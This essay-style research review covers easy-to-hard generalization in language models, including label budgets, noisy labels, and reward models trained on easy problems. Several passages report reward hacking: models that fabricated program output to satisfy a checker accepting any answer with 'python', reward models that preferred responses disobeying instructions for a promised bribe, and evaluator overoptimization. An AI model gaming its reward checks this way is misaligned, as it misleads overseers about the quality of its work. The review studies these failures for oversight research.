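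Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, provide some evidence for elicitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small 2025 model, on short sums that it already got right in all eight attempts, and tested it on longer sums with bigger numbers. Plain fine-tuning raised its accuracy on a single attempt from 10.6% to 14.6%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts stayed at about 51%. The model seems to have become more reliable on sums it could already sometimes do, without learning to solve many new ones. A more direct test would be to sort the hard questions by whether the model sometimes gets them right before training, and then see which ones improve. None of the studies in the table did this.

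Kordi and colleagues argue that human ratings put questions in the hard group that models find easy, which would make easy-to-hard generalization look better than it is. Their own ranking has the opposite problem, because a group of questions that most models miss will contain few that a model can answer with a little prompting. For example, their hardest tenth includes a third-grade ARC question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B both got it wrong. Hase and colleagues partly tested the explanation about human ratings by sorting questions by how hard they were for 7-billion-parameter models, and SGR for the 70-billion-parameter model stayed high. But the larger model may still be able to answer questions that the smaller ones miss.

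The amount of training varies widely between easy-to-hard experiments. Hase and colleagues made about 12 updates when fine-tuning. At the settings Burns and colleagues describe for chess, training on 50,000 puzzles takes about 7,800 updates, which gives the model far more opportunity to specialize in easy problems. Nobody has varied the amount of training within an easy-to-hard experiment. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) comes closest, reporting that accuracy on knowledge questions peaked at 240 training examples and often fell significantly with more. At 1,920 examples, the result depended heavily on how well the model already knew the training material.

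SGR compares easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compare each trained model with the untrained one, and the two comparisons can give very different impressions of the same result. On the hard GSM8K problems, Llama-2-70b solved about 24% with easy examples and 28% with hard ones. If it solves about 5% with no examples, as it does on the whole set, easy examples add 19 points and hard ones add 23, so SGR is about 83%, close to the reported 79%. A model that already writes out its reasoning without being shown how would solve many more problems with no examples, and the same 4-point gap between easy and hard examples would then produce a far lower SGR.

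Instruction training may already have done much of what easy examples do for a base model, which may explain some of the difference between the base models that Hase and colleagues mostly used and the instruction-trained models in the re-test. A small result from Hiss and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to prefer its more confident solutions on GSM8K problems that it always got right, and its accuracy on the full test rose by 3.3 points. The same method did not help the instruction-trained version of the model.

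The difference between factual questions and long chains of reasoning doesn't fully explain when training on easy examples works. Chess and the weaker GSM8K result fit the pattern of easy examples failing for long reasoning. But most MMLU-Pro and ARC questions test knowledge, and the re-test still found little or no transfer over large gaps in difficulty. Sun and colleagues' mathematics experiments, covered in a later section, complicate the pattern further because training a model to produce solutions gave different results from training one to judge them.

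In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual datasets are unrealistically convenient because nothing in the questions stands out to the model more than whether an answer is true, the training sets are balanced, and every question has an answer that the model can give. They built datasets that lack each of these properties, and no easy-to-hard technique performed reliably well on any of the three challenges.

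Test questions may have been in the models' pretraining data. If a model has memorized the answers, examples of any difficulty might prompt it to output them, which would push SGR toward 100%. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues could rule this out for their models. Hase and colleagues suspect that one of theirs, Qwen-72b, was trained on StrategyQA data with the reasoning included. It scored about 85% on the hard questions with examples in the prompt, while Llama-2-70b and Mixtral stayed below 70%. The obvious test is to use questions written after a model's pretraining data was collected, but none of the studies in the table did so.

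### Newer models and harder exams

Most of these results come from models several generations behind the current ones. No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison of unsupervised, easy-trained and hard-trained runs on leading models from 2025 or 2026. The experiments on newer models are smaller or address a somewhat different question.

Hiss and colleagues' results on sums show a distance effect much like the one Hase and colleagues found. Fine-tuning reached 19.4% when the training sums came from the same size range as the test, against 14.6% with smaller sums. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on problems the model always solved raised its test accuracy only from 67.8% to 68.1%. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested problems that can be written as graphs, such as planning tasks. Training on small graphs improved performance on larger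 ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning worked best.

Two other studies reached different conclusions about whether to include hard examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. Training with hard examples, which made up 13.5% of the data, led to lower accuracy on unfamiliar data than training on only easy and medium ones. The hard examples caused larger changes to the model's parameters at each step, which may explain how such a small share lowered accuracy. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied distillation in which a student model learns from a teacher model's feedback on the student's own attempts. Students trained only on grade-school problems, or only on extremely hard ones, generally did worse than students trained on a broad mix.

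*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) comes closest to a test on new questions. It trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on either the easier or the harder part of GSM8K, then tested it on 15 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The easy-trained model solved five problems (33.3%), the same as the untrained model, and the hard-trained model solved six (40.0%). A difference of one problem is almost no evidence about which training data is better.

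The one attempt on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was inconclusive. Kordi and colleagues split its extended version, which has fewer than 550 questions, into ten parts. This left fewer than 55 questions for each training run, and the models showed no clear sign of learning the task. A two-way split would give larger training sets, but the hard half would have fewer than 275 questions. Setting aside 160 of them for training, as Hase and colleagues did, would leave fewer than 115 for testing.

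No one appears to have published an easy-to-hard experiment on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam has enough questions, but an experimenter would first have to remove those with unreliable answer keys and find easy questions in the same subjects elsewhere.

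## Spending a labeling budget on clean easy labels or noisy hard ones

Easy-to-hard experiments usually give each training run the same number of correct labels. But a developer who has to buy labels gets fewer hard ones than easy ones for the same money, and more of the hard ones will be wrong. Easy labels can therefore be the better purchase even if a correct hard label is more useful for training than a correct easy one.

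### Testing cost and noise separately

Hase and colleagues ran one experiment on the cost of hard labels and another on the errors in them, both with linear probes on Llama-2-70b. In the first, they assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. They trained probes on 10 to 320 labels and compared runs with the same total cost, such as 40 easy labels and 20 hard ones. The easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions in most of these comparisons.

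The comparison of labeling errors used easy and hard training sets of the same size, with hard labels assumed to be wrong twice as often as easy ones. On MMLU's science questions, high-school labels became the better choice once 10% of them and 20% of the college labels were wrong.

The assumption that hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones has little evidence behind it. Hase and colleagues note that their science set has about twice as many high-school questions as college ones, but the number of questions doesn't show how much each costs to label. The assumption about error rates has better support. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts answer 89.8% of MMLU questions correctly and at most 72% of the graduate-level questions in GPQA, which gives error rates of about 10% and at least 28%. On some specialized physics problems, people who have or are studying for a PhD get as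 many as 40% wrong. Some of the 10% on MMLU probably reflects mistakes in the answer key, which would make the real difference in error rates larger.

### The value of a noisy label

Suppose every label is a yes or a no, and a random error flips it with probability *p*, whatever the question. A model that is wrong on a share *R* of questions disagrees with a label in two situations: the model is wrong and the label is right, or the model is right and the label is wrong. Its total rate of disagreement is

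$$D = (1-p)R + p(1-R) = p + (1-2p)R$$

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, credits this result to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who introduced the random-flip model in 1988. As long as *p* is below one half, the better of two models still disagrees with the labels less often, so training on noisy labels points in the right direction. But the signal is weaker. If one model is wrong on 10% of questions and another on 20%, then with *p* = 20% they disagree with 26% and 32% of the labels. The 10-point difference has shrunk to 6 points. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a difference 0.6 times as large takes 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as many labels. In general, *n* noisy labels are worth roughly

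$$n_{\text{clean}} \approx n(1-2p)^2$$

*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives the two standard bounds behind this rule. Each bound is a number of examples that is enough to learn a good classifier with high probability, and the bound for noisy labels is the clean one divided by (1 − 2*p*)². These are worst-case guarantees that leave out constants, so the rule gives only a rough estimate of how many noisy labels can replace one clean label.

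The following table applies it to a budget that buys either 100 easy labels or 50 hard ones.

| Purchase | Labels | Error rate | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 10% | 64 |
| Hard | 50 | 20% | 18 |
| Hard, with the experts' minimum error rate on GPQA | 50 | 28% | 10 |
| Hard, with the highest error rate on specialized physics | 50 | 40% | 2 |

With four answer options and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the same reasoning gives a factor of (1 − 4*p*/3)². The 100 easy labels are then worth about 75 clean ones, and the 50 hard labels at 20% error are worth about 27, so the ratio between them is smaller.

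The rule assumes that errors are random. It also assumes that a clean easy label is worth as much as a clean hard one, ignoring any loss in transfer from easy problems to hard ones. If a clean easy label is worth only a fraction *t* of a clean hard one, the 100 easy labels are worth 64*t*, and they are still the better purchase if *t* is above 18/64, or about 0.28.

In Hase and colleagues' noise experiment, easy labels with a 10% error rate were about as useful as hard labels with a 20% error rate. This implies that *t* is roughly 0.56 under the yes-or-no rule and 0.72 under the four-option rule. Easy labels at half the price of hard ones would then be modestly better value, which fits the result of their cost experiment. But *t* varies, and Kordi and colleagues found that transfer weakens as the difference in difficulty grows. *t* also falls as the budget grows if the easy-trained model's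 accuracy levels off below what hard labels could achieve, because extra easy labels are worth nothing after that point.

The developer could also pay several people to label the same hard question. If three labelers independently err 20% of the time, their majority vote errs 10.4% of the time. But 50 labels then cover only about 17 questions, and under the rule, they are equivalent to 10 clean labels instead of 18. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* likewise finds that voting needs slightly more labels in total than training on the noisy labels directly. Experiments don't fully agree. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) added errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that relabeling old examples became more important relative to buying new ones as the error rate rose. Relabeling also makes sense when good hard questions are scarcer than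 people to answer them.

### Errors with a pattern

Suppose the labelers ignore relativity and so mislabel every question about a fast-moving observer, and that these questions make up 20% of the hard set. The error rate is 20%, as in the example above, but a model that learns the correct physics fails to match 20% of the labels, while a model that learns the labelers' mistake matches all of them. Buying more labels strengthens the evidence for the wrong model. The rule would value 5,000 of these labels at 1,800 clean ones, even though training on them produces the mistake. A capable model is more likely to learn such a pattern, and it can learn to report its labelers' beliefs in the same way.

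Label errors do less harm when their rate varies by question but always stays below one half, a model Diochnos describes called Massart noise. The correct answer is then the most likely label for every question, so the correct classifier still disagrees with the fewest labels on average. Errors do more harm when labelers are wrong more often than right on a recognizable group of questions, which an overall error rate of 20% can easily hide.

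The same distinction matters in reinforcement learning, where a checker rewards answers it judges correct. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the checker's errors with one number, *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the rates at which it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. If both rates equal *p*, then *J* is 1 − 2*p*, the factor that appears squared in the rule above. Errors mainly slow learning when *J* is positive, but the model gets worse when *J* is negative. This analysis treats the error rates as fixed, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that when an error depends on a property of the answer, such as its format, the model can learn to trigger or avoid it, so training can change how often the error happens.

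Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built errors into the checker that rewarded their answers. Moderate random errors delayed training but barely changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a common format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. When the checker accepted near misses, nearly every attempt earned the reward by about the 50th training step, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The models learned to write what looked like a program and make up its output, in one case giving −33.054 for the sum above, which equals 79.637. The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. One lopsided pattern of errors caused a collapse, while a symmetrical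 version with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

Real human labeling mistakes also reduce accuracy. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with the database queries that answer them, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original labels gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected labels for the same questions. They also explain why earlier work had found reinforcement learning surprisingly tolerant of bad labels. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one dataset were right.

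### Long solutions with wrong answers

On difficult mathematics, noisy hard data can beat clean easier data. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) took 42,274 exam and competition problems with full solutions and had GPT-4o-mini split them into 67,328 smaller problems. They replaced a chosen share of the solutions with incorrect ones, then fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B on one set or the other. Training on full problems with 90% incorrect solutions gave about 11 points higher accuracy on MATH than training on smaller problems with 10% incorrect solutions. On several of the five tests, it also beat training on smaller problems with no incorrect solutions.

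This is probably because a solution with a wrong final answer can still be mostly right. He et al. checked 60 incorrect solutions per source model by hand and found that only 11.7% of the steps in those from GPT-4o-mini were faulty. If 90% of the solutions in a training set are like this, only about one step in ten is faulty. In incorrect solutions from Command-R-2024-03, a weaker model, 62.6% of the steps were faulty, and training on its solutions did worse than training on the smaller problems in four of the five tests. For long solutions, the share of faulty steps is therefore a better error rate than the share of wrong answers.

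These results don't settle the question for easy-to-hard training. Before the comparison, the model had trained on school mathematics and the three easiest levels of MATH, so it may already have gained most of the benefit of easy problems. The smaller problems were also pieces of the hard ones, and they didn't show the model how to combine those pieces.

### Buying both kinds

A budget can also pay for a mix of clean and noisy labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compared correct labels at an invented price of $1 with unreliable ones at $0.10. The unreliable labels came from a small model answering the same kind of question, so the labels were noisy but the questions were no easier. Llama-3-8B was trained first on the unreliable labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over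 three tests of commonsense and reading.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Unreliable share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a very small budget, the number of labels matters most, and on a large one there is no reason to buy unreliable labels. In between, a mixture works best. At $257, the mixture has nine unreliable labels for every correct one, but each kind takes up about half the budget because unreliable labels are much cheaper.

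Larger models need fewer labels. On MMLU, between 256 and 1,024 correct labels brought out most of what Llama-3-70B knew, but did not reliably do so for Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten labels. If a few dozen labels are enough for a strong model, a developer may be able to afford clean hard ones by paying several experts to check each label. Easy labels are most useful when reliable hard labels are unaffordable. Mallen and Belrose leave the use of easier problems to future work.

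There is little evidence yet on mixing clean easy labels with noisy hard ones. When He et al. added smaller problems with 10% wrong answers to full problems with 50% wrong answers, average accuracy over five tests rose from 35.4% to 36.0%. They report bigger gains in other mixtures, but two of their runs with different training data have identical scores on all five tests, probably because of a copying error.

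*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that combining labels from a different set of problems with unreliable labels on the target problems generally does not lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data, because both sources are biased. Filtering the unreliable labels may help more than adding labels from other problems. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) scored how far to trust each unreliable label, and training on the trusted ones matched and sometimes beat training on correct labels. The filter tended to favor easier problems early in training, so filtering noisy hard labels may partly amount to choosing easier problems.

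Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that a source's accuracy alone does not determine how useful its labels are. In one of their examples, two groups of labelers both have an average squared error of 5, but a model trained on one group's labels has an error of 3, while a model trained on the other's has an error of 6. The model filters out mistakes it can't represent, so its error depends on whether it can represent the labelers' largest mistakes. Unlabeled data cannot distinguish the two cases, but clean labels on the target problems can. The number of clean labels needed depends on how many sources are being compared, not on the size of the model. The proofs cover only simple learners, such as linear probes, and sources that all label the same problems.

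### Making the choice

For labels with random errors, the considerations above combine into one condition. Let *c* be the cost of a label and *p* its error rate, with subscripts for easy and hard. Easy labels are the better purchase if

$$t \cdot \frac{c_{\text{hard}}}{c_{\text{easy}}} \cdot \left(\frac{1-2p_{\text{easy}}}{1-2p_{\text{hard}}}\right)^2 > 1$$

The developer can estimate labeling costs from a small trial batch of each kind, and error rates by having better experts recheck a sample. If the true error rate is 20%, rechecking 100 labels gives an estimate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. To estimate *t*, the developer can train on increasing amounts of easy and hard data and compare the results on a small set of hard problems with carefully verified answers.

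The developer also needs to know whether the errors have a pattern. Sorting them by topic and having two people label the same questions independently can help reveal one. On four-option questions, two labelers who are both wrong at random will choose the same wrong answer a third of the time. A much higher rate suggests a shared misconception or a misleading question, and the formula will then overvalue the hard labels.

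There is more reason to buy easy labels when the hard labels are wrong nearly half the time or wrong in a consistent way, or when a model trained on easy problems keeps improving on verified hard problems as it gets more labels. If that model's accuracy levels off early, or if the hard solutions contain mistakes in only a few steps, the money is better spent on hard problems. A developer who needs only a few dozen labels should first find out what it would cost to have several experts agree on each hard answer.

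All of these estimates except cost and the easy labels' error rate require some hard problems with verified answers. Without such problems, the developer has to extrapolate from the hardest problems that people can still check.

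## Training a reward model on easy problems and using it on hard ones

A developer with reliable easy labels can use them to train a model that judges solutions instead of one that writes them. Judging may transfer better to hard problems than writing does. A model has to find the whole route to the answer to solve a hard problem, but it only has to notice whether a step goes wrong to judge a solution, and many steps in a hard solution are as simple as those in an easy one. Based on this idea, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on easy mathematics problems, scored solutions to hard problems with them, and used the scores to get better answers from the model writing the solutions.

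### Three kinds of reward model

The study used MATH, with levels 1 to 3 as the easy problems and levels 4 and 5 as the hard ones. The generators, which write solutions, and the evaluators, which score them, both started from Llemma, a mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The test set has 500 problems, 262 of them at levels 4 and 5.

The training solutions stand in for human work, but language models wrote them. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in the PRM800K dataset, and people marked each step as right or wrong. ChatGPT wrote those in the MetaMath dataset, whose step labels come from Math-Shepherd, an automatic procedure that estimates how often a step leads to the right final answer.

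An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution is right. Sun and colleagues trained theirs by sampling 32 solutions to each easy question and checking the final answers against the key. A process reward model predicts whether each step is right. The study also introduced a model trained on both kinds of label. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter versions trained on PRM800K, measured on balanced sets where guessing would score 50%.

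| Reward model | Judging single steps | Judging whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Process | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Combined | 79.8% | 74.4% |

The outcome model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions agreed more with the process model's than with those labels. Sun and colleagues adopt an earlier explanation, that learning to recognize correct steps is simpler for a model than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's. If that is right, an outcome model trained on easy problems also learns something about steps, which may explain why it remains useful on hard ones.

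### From scores to an answer

The evaluator scores every sampled solution to a hard problem, and there are two common ways to turn the scores into one answer. Best-of-*n* samples *n* solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Process and combined models score each step with a probability *p*, so the step scores first have to become one number per solution. Sun and colleagues found that the lowest step score worked well for best-of-*n*, and the product of the step scores for weighted voting:

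$$\text{total}(a) = \sum_{s \,\text{ending in}\, a} \; \prod_{i} p_i(s)$$

In one of their level-5 problems, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and 90 seconds to travel down a hallway at the same speed. The robot moves 400 meters an hour and 90 seconds is a fortieth of an hour, so the hallway is 10 meters long. A tempting mistake is to divide 90 by 2.5, which gives 36. Here is a small vote on this problem, with invented step scores.

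| Solution | Answer | Step scores | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.135 |
| B | 36 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.160 |
| C | 36 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.090 |
| D | 10 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.648 |
| E | 10 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.280 |
| F | 25 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

A plain majority vote picks 36, which gets three of the six votes. Best-of-*n* picks solution F, whose answer of 25 is wrong, because the evaluator failed to detect its mistake. The weighted totals are 0.385 for 36, 0.928 for 10 and 0.729 for 25, so weighted voting picks 10, the right answer. One undeserved high score is enough to make best-of-*n* pick a wrong answer, but in a weighted vote that score has to exceed the combined scores of all the solutions that reached the right answer.

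In the experiment, 139 sampled solutions answered 36 and 99 answered 10. The solutions answering 36 had a total score of 11.3, and those answering 10 had 23.7, so the weighted vote chose 10 over the more common answer. The margin was larger on a level-4 problem about a polygon, where 132 solutions with a wrong answer had a total score of 0.03 and 94 correct solutions had 17.3.

### Results on contest mathematics

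Generators trained only on levels 1 to 3 did nearly as well as generators trained on all five levels. The largest gap in any fine-tuned comparison was 32.2% against 35.4%, for the 34-billion-parameter model writing one solution per problem. On the 262 problems in levels 4 and 5, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 39 (14.9%) after training on easy MetaMath problems, 36 (13.7%) after training on all levels, and 40 (15.3%) after training on hard problems only. Easy training did almost as well as hard training on these levels, but neither solved many of the problems.

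Reranking helped more. The 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the full test with 1,024 sampled solutions per problem. Generators of the same size trained on easy problems reached 43.4% or 46.0%, depending on the training data, with majority voting over 256 samples, so some of the difference may come from the extra samples. Weighted voting beat majority voting by more on levels 4 and 5 than on levels 1 to 3. A 34-billion evaluator greatly improved a 7-billion generator, and a 7-billion evaluator still improved a 34-billion generator.

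Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do, because the evaluators' advantage over majority voting is larger on hard problems. I don't think this follows, since majority voting already gets many easy problems right, which leaves less for an evaluator to add. The reranking charts compare easy-trained evaluators with majority voting, not with evaluators trained on all five levels, so they don't measure how much an evaluator loses by training only on easy problems. They do show that an evaluator with no labels from levels 4 and 5 can still tell better solutions from worse ones there. Reranking can only select from the solutions the generator writes, and on many level-5 problems none of the samples was correct.

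The evaluator's score can also be used as a reward to train the generator with reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues mainly used two algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). PPO adjusts the generator in small steps based on scores for new solutions it produces during training, while DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse solutions. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on MetaMath. Correct answers to problems at levels 1 to 3 were available in every run.

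| Training | All levels | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions only | 28.8% | 44.1% | 14.9% | 39 |
| PPO on easy questions, no reward model | 32.2% | 50.8% | 15.3% | 40 |
| PPO on all questions, with reward model | 34.0% | 53.8% | 16.0% | 42 |
| DPO on easy questions, with reward model | 34.0% | 53.8% | 16.0% | 42 |
| DPO on all questions, with reward model | 29.2% | 49.6% | 10.7% | 28 |
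| PPO on all questions, with hard answers too | 31.2% | 50.8% | 13.4% | 35 |

Overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, beating the best earlier reinforcement-learning result, 33.0% from a model trained on all levels. But on levels 4 and 5, the number of problems solved rose only from 39 to 42 out of 262, or from 14.9% to 16.0%. The other 23 newly solved problems were easy ones. The standard error of the accuracy on the hard problems is about 2.3 points, so a gain of 1.1 points could easily be chance. DPO also solved 42 hard problems without training on any hard questions, and did much worse when hard questions were added to its training. The same experiment on PRM800K data was somewhat more encouraging, with the number of hard problems solved rising from 32 to 39.

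The experiment also used some hard labels. Sun and colleagues chose when to stop each reinforcement-learning run by its accuracy on 500 validation problems, which covered all five difficulty levels. Someone working on problems with unknown answers couldn't do that.

### Results on coding problems

The APPS dataset sorts programming problems into introductory, interview and competition levels. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama on introductory problems and trained an outcome reward model of the same size on problems from that level. They then used the reward model to pick the best of 16 programs. The table gives the share of problems on which the 34-billion-parameter model's program passed every test.

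| Level | One sample | Best of 16 | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory (100 problems) | 21.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Interview (300 problems) | 3.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Competition (100 problems) | 0.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

On interview problems, the selected programs also beat the most probable program from a generator fine-tuned on all levels, which solved 5.0%. The last column shows the most that any evaluator could achieve by choosing among the 16 programs. The easy-trained evaluator reached 68% of that limit on introductory problems, 58% on interview problems and 38% on competition problems. The competition figure is three problems out of eight, so the decline is only weak evidence that the evaluator's judgment gets worse as problems get harder.

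### What reward models learn from easy comparisons

A reward model can score well on test problems without having learned the rule its trainers had in mind. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) looked for this in *Generalization Analogies* by building 69 pairs of datasets in eight categories, with one dataset in each pair for training and the other for testing. Their reward models predict which of two responses better follows an instruction.

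| Category | Example: training data → test data |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | Easy pattern puzzles → much harder ones |
| Quality | Telling poor responses from worse ones → telling good ones from better ones |
| Skill | Python programming → US history |
| Context | Mathematics questions → a fictional character doing mathematics |
| Encoding | English responses → Spanish responses |
| Similarity to pretraining data | Ordinary instructions → puzzles unlike most internet text |
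| Spurious cues | The better response is always shorter → it is always longer |
| Unwanted personas | Ordinary instructions → temptations to flatter, take a bribe or repeat a common misconception |

The difficulty category covers easy-to-hard generalization and defines difficulty by how many English speakers could judge the response. After training on easy pattern puzzles, LLaMA-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, scored about 75% on much harder ones, where guessing would score 50%. After training on Python problems, it scored 84% on US history questions. Results like these suggest that the model had learned what it means to follow an instruction.

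The last two categories show that it hadn't. In one test, the instruction tells the responder to avoid some behavior but adds that the responder would receive $100 for doing it anyway. After training on ordinary instructions, the reward model gave higher scores to responses that disobeyed. It also gave higher scores to accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

Clymer and colleagues compared the trained reward model with an untrained rule that picks the response to which the language model assigns higher probability. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples but was right on only 66%. The researchers doubt that it learned the rule, because the rate of agreement hardly depended on how accurate the rule was on the training data. They suggest, on weak evidence, that reward models most easily learn to rely on features that are common in internet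 text, such as sounding like a helpful person.

This could easily happen in easy-to-hard training. Correct solutions to easy problems usually also look like competent textbook solutions, so the labels can't separate being correct from looking competent. But a wrong solution to a hard problem can look just as competent. Larger models did better on the first six categories of the table but not, on average, on the last two, so scale alone may not fix the problem. Clymer and colleagues collected the 15 most challenging pairs, including two from the difficulty category, into a benchmark called GENIES. Even the best training method was near or below chance on six of them.

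For most of the pairs Clymer and colleagues tried, replacing six of the 650 training examples with examples from the test distribution was enough to change the result completely. The length cue was an exception, as the reward model kept scoring shorter responses higher even when 10% of its training examples contradicted the cue. A few carefully verified hard problems may therefore have a disproportionately large effect, but not on every shortcut.

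### Harder mathematics and other subjects

Later benchmarks test process reward models more directly, by checking whether they can find the first wrong step in a step-by-step solution. The usual score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracies on flawed and on correct solutions. A model that accepts 90% of correct solutions but finds the error in only 10% of flawed ones scores 18, while a simple average would give it 50. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists several early such benchmarks with problems adapted from GSM8K and MATH, which also supply much of the training data.

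Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, extended the test to olympiad problems with a benchmark of 3,400 solutions. They found that most openly available process reward models failed to generalize beyond GSM8K and MATH. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that one reward model, Skywork-PRM-1.5B, scored 59.0 on GSM8K, 48.0 on MATH and about 19 on each of the two olympiad sets. The paper also reports that its own reward model, trained only on MATH, beat Skywork's on both olympiad sets. It describes this as strong generalization from easier to harder problems, but Skywork's scores of about 19 are a low baseline.

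The quality of the easy labels seems to matter. Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on the human step labels in PRM800K, and it did better than public models trained on automatically estimated step labels. Those estimates depend on final answers, which become a less reliable sign of sound reasoning as problems get harder. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on the two olympiad sets. An outcome reward model trained on easy problems therefore learns from labels that closely match whether the reasoning is sound, but is then used on problems where that match is much weaker.

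The labels for these benchmarks are hard to produce too. Zheng and colleagues hired doctoral-level mathematics experts and had to give them reference solutions because the experts hesitated without them. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts couldn't agree.

The table shows scores for finding the first error on two newer benchmarks. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in these solutions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that ran the MATH experiments, used 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems in *LSR-Ben*.

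| Evaluator | ProcessBench (mathematics) | Hard2Verify (olympiad proofs) | LSR-Ben (science and logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, process reward model | 78.3 | 37.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B, process reward model | 77.8 | 26.0 | 28.7 |
| The 2024 study's combined model, 7 billion parameters | 45.9 | not tested | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general model | 52.6 | 2.5 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5, general model | not tested | 69.7 | not tested |
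| Gemini-3.8-flash, general model | 83.4 | not tested | 63.8 |

The best process reward model lost about half its score when tested on either new benchmark. Difficulty explains only part of the drop on Hard2Verify. Its problems also mostly ask for proofs, its solutions come from stronger models, and its graders marked unsupported steps wrong. LSR-Ben differs more in subject than in difficulty. Its logic problems include one-paragraph puzzles, and its science questions come from MMLU-Pro.

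In LSR-Ben's comparison, the combined model did better than the plain process model on mathematics (45.9 against 41.9) but worse on science and logic (9.3 against 16.1). LSR-Ben set both models' cutoffs for calling a step wrong using 40 labeled examples from each subject, which a developer may not have.

Evaluators usually err by overlooking mistakes. Pandit and colleagues found that weak evaluators marked nearly every step as correct. Llama-3.3-70B's scores on finding the first error imply that it accepted about 98% of sound solutions and found the error in about 1% of flawed ones. On LSR-Ben, the four best process reward models passed over the first error in 53% of flawed solutions on average, against 27% for the four best general models. These process reward models missed two thirds of the errors that involved wrong background knowledge, as one would expect of models trained on mathematics.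 An evaluator that overlooks errors on unfamiliar problems is particularly bad to optimize against, because it already gives many wrong solutions a high score.

General models that reason about each step did much better than the specialized process reward models. A reward model trained on easy problems therefore now has to do better than a strong general model asked to check the solution. The result isn't evidence for easy-to-hard generalization, though, because GPT-5 and Gemini trained on undisclosed data that probably included hard problems with answers.

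### Overoptimization

Accuracy on a fixed set of solutions can make an evaluator look safer than it is. Training a generator against the evaluator, or running a best-of-*n* search, favors the highest-scoring solutions over typical ones, and some of the highest scores are mistakes. Researchers call it overoptimization when raising the evaluator's score makes the real results worse.

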